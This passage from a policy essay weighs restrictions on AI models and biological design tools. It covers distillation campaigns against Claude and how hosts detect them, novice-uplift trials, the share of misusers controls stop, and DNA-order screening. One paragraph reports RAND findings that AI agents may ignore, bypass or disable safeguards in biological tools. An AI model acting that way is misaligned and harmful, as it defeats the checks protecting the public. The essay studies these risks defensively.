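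Matching an older model is also different from matching the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this point with another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is how long open models took to match a closed model's score of 51, and it doesn't show how long they would take to reach 60.

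### Distillation

A rival can shorten its own development by distilling a closed model, which requires only hosted access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee.

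Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and estimated that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

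A host usually can't recognise distillation from a single request, because each one may look like ordinary work. Anthropic therefore looks for very large volumes of requests on a few subjects, repeated structures, and accounts that act together. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

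By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had reported early evidence that new defences left distillers with around 90 to 99% less data. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure refers to tokens of the model's reasoning, the working it produces to reach an answer. Anthropic also claimed a false positive rate below 0.1% and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

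If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. The higher figure is about the total that all three companies in the February disclosure obtained, and the lower figure is ten times what DeepSeek obtained. None of these disclosures shows how much data a rival needs to copy a useful ability, so it is unclear whether the remaining exchanges would be enough.

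It is also uncertain how much distillation shortens the lag. The three agencies believe it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Anthropic also argues that these laboratories' apparently rapid progress depends in significant part on what they took from American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, because it sells access to the model in question and favours tighter export controls. The new defences offer a rough test. If they hold and distillation mattered as much as Anthropic thinks, open models released in 2027 should fall further behind. If the defences hold but the lag stays at a few months, distillation was probably not the main reason the lag was so short.

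Distillation probably spreads some abilities more readily than others. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. A host that refuses dangerous questions also keeps those answers out of the rival's training data. A distilled model may therefore gain general skills without the specific knowledge that the original model withheld, although better reasoning could help it work some of that out.

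### Rebuilding a biological tool with an AI agent

Rebuilding a biological design tool independently takes less time than rebuilding a language model. Human teams took about four months to publish a comparable version of AlphaFold 3. The Frontier Model Forum argued in July 2026 that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from scientific papers, documentation, public benchmark data and open-source software. They might also help someone restore an ability the developers had filtered out, or find a substitute tool.

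The Forum based this argument on conversations with experts. It does not report that an agent has rebuilt a restricted tool, but it asks developers to test whether one can. An agent can replace programmers more easily than it can replace data or computing. Training Chai-1, one of the AlphaFold 3 imitators, took about a month, so an agent that wrote perfect code instantly could have cut the four months to about one at best. If a tool learned from unpublished laboratory measurements, an agent with only public sources would lack the data to train a faithful copy.

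AI agents could make more difference to obscure tools than to well-known ones. At present, low demand gives a specialised tool some protection from copying. If an agent could copy the tool in days, one person could have a private version without waiting for a group to publish a substitute. The control would no longer restrict that person, even though it would still appear to be working for everyone else.

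Safeguards built into individual biological tools may not help much. The Forum cites recent RAND experiments suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It concludes that the agent's developer, the tool's developer and whoever runs the computers all need their own controls, such as logs and human review of higher-risk work.

### How much the capability helps

The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial. It had 153 novices in two groups, one that could use language models and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered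 their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completion of the whole workflow. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far from statistically significant. An interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with a language model to about 7 points better.

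The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. The language-model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, its rate was 69%, compared with 55% for the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

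The 2 points of uplift in the worked case are well within the range of these results, but so is zero. If uplift were 7 points, the top of the calculated interval, the number of attacks averted in 5 months would rise from 0.023 to about 0.08. Narrowing the range would take a much larger and very expensive trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 7%, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group, nearly 30 times as many as took part.

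Models have improved since the trial, so a new one might help a novice more. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3, which was among the strongest models in mid-2025, scores 147.3, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 12 points more. But open models have improved too, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scores 4 points more than o3. The trial compared language models with the internet alone, whereas a control imposed now can only withhold the extra help a restricted model gives over the best open one. That extra help could be smaller than the uplift in the trial, even if the restricted model is much more capable than anything the novices used.

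No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another study of novices, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. People with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The difference is plausible, because a model can supply an answer directly but cannot steady somebody's hands or notice that a cell culture is contaminated. A benchmark of written questions is therefore a poor source for the uplift term in the formula.

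Developers have nonetheless had to decide on safeguards without a reliable figure. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Guerra of RAND explains that the risk is very hard to test from start to finish, so researchers depend on tests of parts of the process. Most of these tests concern novices using language models, so they do not show how much a specialised design tool would help an expert.

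### How many misusers a control stops

Nobody has measured this share for any control on AI models or biological design tools. Measuring it would require knowing who intended harm, which of those people the control blocked, and what they did next.

Researchers and companies have measured some things related to harm reduction, including how often a model refuses a set of test questions, how many accounts a company has banned and how much data distillers still obtain. A model that refuses 90% of test questions may stop fewer than 90% of misusers, since one person can ask again, use a stolen account or download another model. The number of banned accounts may exceed the number of people banned, since one person may open many accounts. Fortra reported an 80% fall in unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use, but criminals may have switched to other tools. The number of misuse attempts per year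 is also poorly known. Anthropic publishes cases of biological misuse that it has disrupted, but a company sees only what happens on its own service and recognises only some of the misuse there.

A single average for the share stopped can also overstate the benefit, because the people most easily stopped may be the least dangerous. Suppose that three of the four yearly attempts come from individuals, and that the capability adds 1 percentage point for them and the control stops 90% of them. The fourth comes from a skilled, well-funded group. The capability adds 5 points for such groups, and the control stops 10% of them. The average uplift is still 2 points and the average share stopped is still 70%, but the control now averts about 0.013 attacks in 5 months instead of 0.023, because it mostly stops the people whom the capability helps least.

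Guerra similarly says in the RAND interview that safeguards in language models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow down a sophisticated state with a biological weapons programme. But a novice may gain far more from a language model than an expert who already knows the material, in which case stopping novices would prevent more attacks than the averages imply.

### Small chances of very large harm

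Whether a one-in-43 chance of preventing an attack justifies keeping a tool from thousands of scientists depends on how bad the attack would be and what the scientists would have done with the tool.

Suppose that a 5-month restriction causes 100 deaths by delaying medical research. If it averts 0.023 attacks, it would save as many lives as it lost if the average successful attack killed about 4,300 people. Most successful attacks would probably kill far fewer. But if one in a hundred started a pandemic that killed a million people, those pandemics alone would bring the average to 10,000, and the restriction would save more lives than it lost. If only one in a thousand did, the average would be 1,000, and the restriction would lose more lives than it saved. The result therefore depends on the chance of such a pandemic, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

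Improving researchers' access changes the result more reliably than improving the guess about pandemics. Suppose the developer admits vetted scientists, so that the restriction delays only 5% of the research and causes 5 deaths instead of 100. Even if some misusers also get access and the share stopped falls from 70% to 60%, the restriction would prevent as many deaths as it causes if an attack killed only 250 people on average. Guerra likewise calls for managed access, with a precise definition of legitimate users, instead of blanket prohibitions.

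The scientists who remain without access may include those working on vaccines, diagnostic tests and better screening. Delaying their work deprives patients of its benefits and weakens defences against an eventual attack. In the worked case, the delay is useful mostly because it gives defenders time to halve the uplift, so a restriction that prevented them from doing so would lose most of its value.

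Under the formula, a 12-month delay is 2.4 times as good as a 5-month delay, so there is no reason to prefer the shorter one if research losses grow at the same rate. But the formula omits three considerations. Defenders can often do their most valuable work first, such as repairing the most widely used software, so later months add less. Each month of delay may also do more harm to research than the last, as more projects come to depend on the missing tool. Finally, a developer can end a delay early if tests are reassuring, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

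A critic can fairly object that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm will justify almost any restriction, since nobody can check the probability. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A short delay with a fixed end answers part of the objection, because the developer must produce evidence before extending it. A permanent restriction has no such requirement, and it is hardest to defend once an open substitute exists, because it still hinders scientists who follow the rules and has almost no remaining benefit.

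### After the software spreads

Once a capability is freely available, the main remaining chokepoint is the company that makes DNA to order, which can screen orders and customers whichever software produced the design. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent tests show that upgraded screening tools can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has rewritten or that a customer has split into fragments, though suppliers will have to keep updating the tools as design software improves. An open letter in June 2026 supported making this screening and record-keeping mandatory. Screening is part of a strategy with four layers that Guerra describes for RAND: control over information, control over materials such as DNA and RNA, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response that includes identifying the attacker. If each layer independently stopped half of the attacks that reached it, all four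 would stop 94%, and the last three would still stop about 88% if open software removed control over information. Screening would do little against a state able to make its own DNA, but Guerra thinks that early detection and attribution might deter such a state.
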